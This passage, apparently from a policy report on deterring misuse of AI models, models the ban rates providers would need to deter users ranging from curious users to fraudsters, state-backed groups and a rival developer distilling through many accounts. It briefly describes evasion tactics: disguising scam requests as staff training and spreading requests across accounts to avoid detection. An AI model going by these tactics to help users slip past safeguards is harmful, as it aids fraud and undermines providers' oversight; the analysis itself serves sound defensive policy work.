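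The feature never increases when the detector arrives, regardless of what happens to AI use. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in the abstracts of computer science papers from 2013 to 2025. Many more style words rose and then fell in frequency after 2022 than in earlier periods, as we would expect if writers were removing words that sounded like AI. The researchers note that newer language models may just use those words less.

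The model is only an analogy for misuse. Using AI to write an essay doesn't harm anyone the way a scam does, and a scammer cares much less about the quality of the prose than about whether the victim pays. The model assumes that people know the detector's exact threshold, but a provider can keep its threshold secret. It also leaves out the loss of accounts and investigators' reviews of a user's history.

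Part of the logic still applies. A scammer who has worked out how to make one request look like staff training can reuse the disguise for the next hundred with almost no extra effort. Once he has the disguise, he may misuse the model more than he would have without the detector. The provider would see fewer requests that look like scams, and a harsher penalty would not help, because it would apply only to requests the detector flags.

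### Required rates for different users

The table applies the break-even formulas to the kinds of user described earlier and to a company with a contract. Each rate is the chance of a ban that a calculating user would have to expect to be deterred.

| User | Gain | Cost of a ban | Rate needed if the user keeps the gain | Rate needed if the user loses it | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
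| Curious user | $1 per violation | $30 | 3% | 3% | Both assumed |
| Opportunist | $20 per violation | $30 | 67% | 40% | Both assumed |
| Professional fraudster | $500 per scam | $10 | None is enough | 98% | Gain and time assumed; price of a phone verification ($0.26) measured |
| State-backed group | $100,000 per operation | $1,000 | None is enough | 99% | Both assumed |
| Rival developer | $0.01 per request | $20 | 0.05% | 0.05% | Both assumed; requests per account reported by Anthropic |
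| Company with a contract | $10,000 per project | $1 million | 1% | 1% | Both assumed |
| Person in crisis | Not financial | Unknown | Formula does not apply | Formula does not apply | Neither measured |

Almost every input is a guess, so the differences between users are more informative than the exact percentages. Providers don't publish the share of violations they punish, so outsiders can't compare these rates with the actual rates.

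The low required rates are probably underestimates. A calculating company would refrain from a violation worth $10,000 if it faced a 1% risk of losing $1 million, but Kleiman notes that people tend to undervalue small risks of large disasters. A curious user, unlike a company, has no lawyers to correct this bias. Tyler cites an estimate that threats do little when the perceived risk is below about 30%. If that is right, deterring even the curious user would take ten times the risk that the formula suggests.

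The rival developer's rate looks tiny because it applies to a single request. If each request is worth one cent to the developer, an account earns back the $20 needed to replace it after 2,000 requests. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's accounts each sent about 850 requests a day at the campaign's peak, so Anthropic would have had to close each account within about two and a half days, on average, to make the accounts unprofitable. If each request were worth ten cents, Anthropic would have had less than six hours. The developer can also use more accounts and send fewer requests a day from each, which gives the provider more time but makes each account harder to recognise.

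Better detection alone has almost no chance of deterring the professional fraudster, but the provider can also raise the cost of a ban and reduce the value of an attempt. If identity checks raised the cost of a ban from $10 to $500, the required rate would fall from 98% to 50% for a fraudster who loses his gain when caught. If the model also refused nine out of ten of his requests, an attempt would be worth $50 on average, and the required rate would fall to 9%, or to 10% if he kept his gain. These figures assume that he cannot get the same help from an open-weight model.
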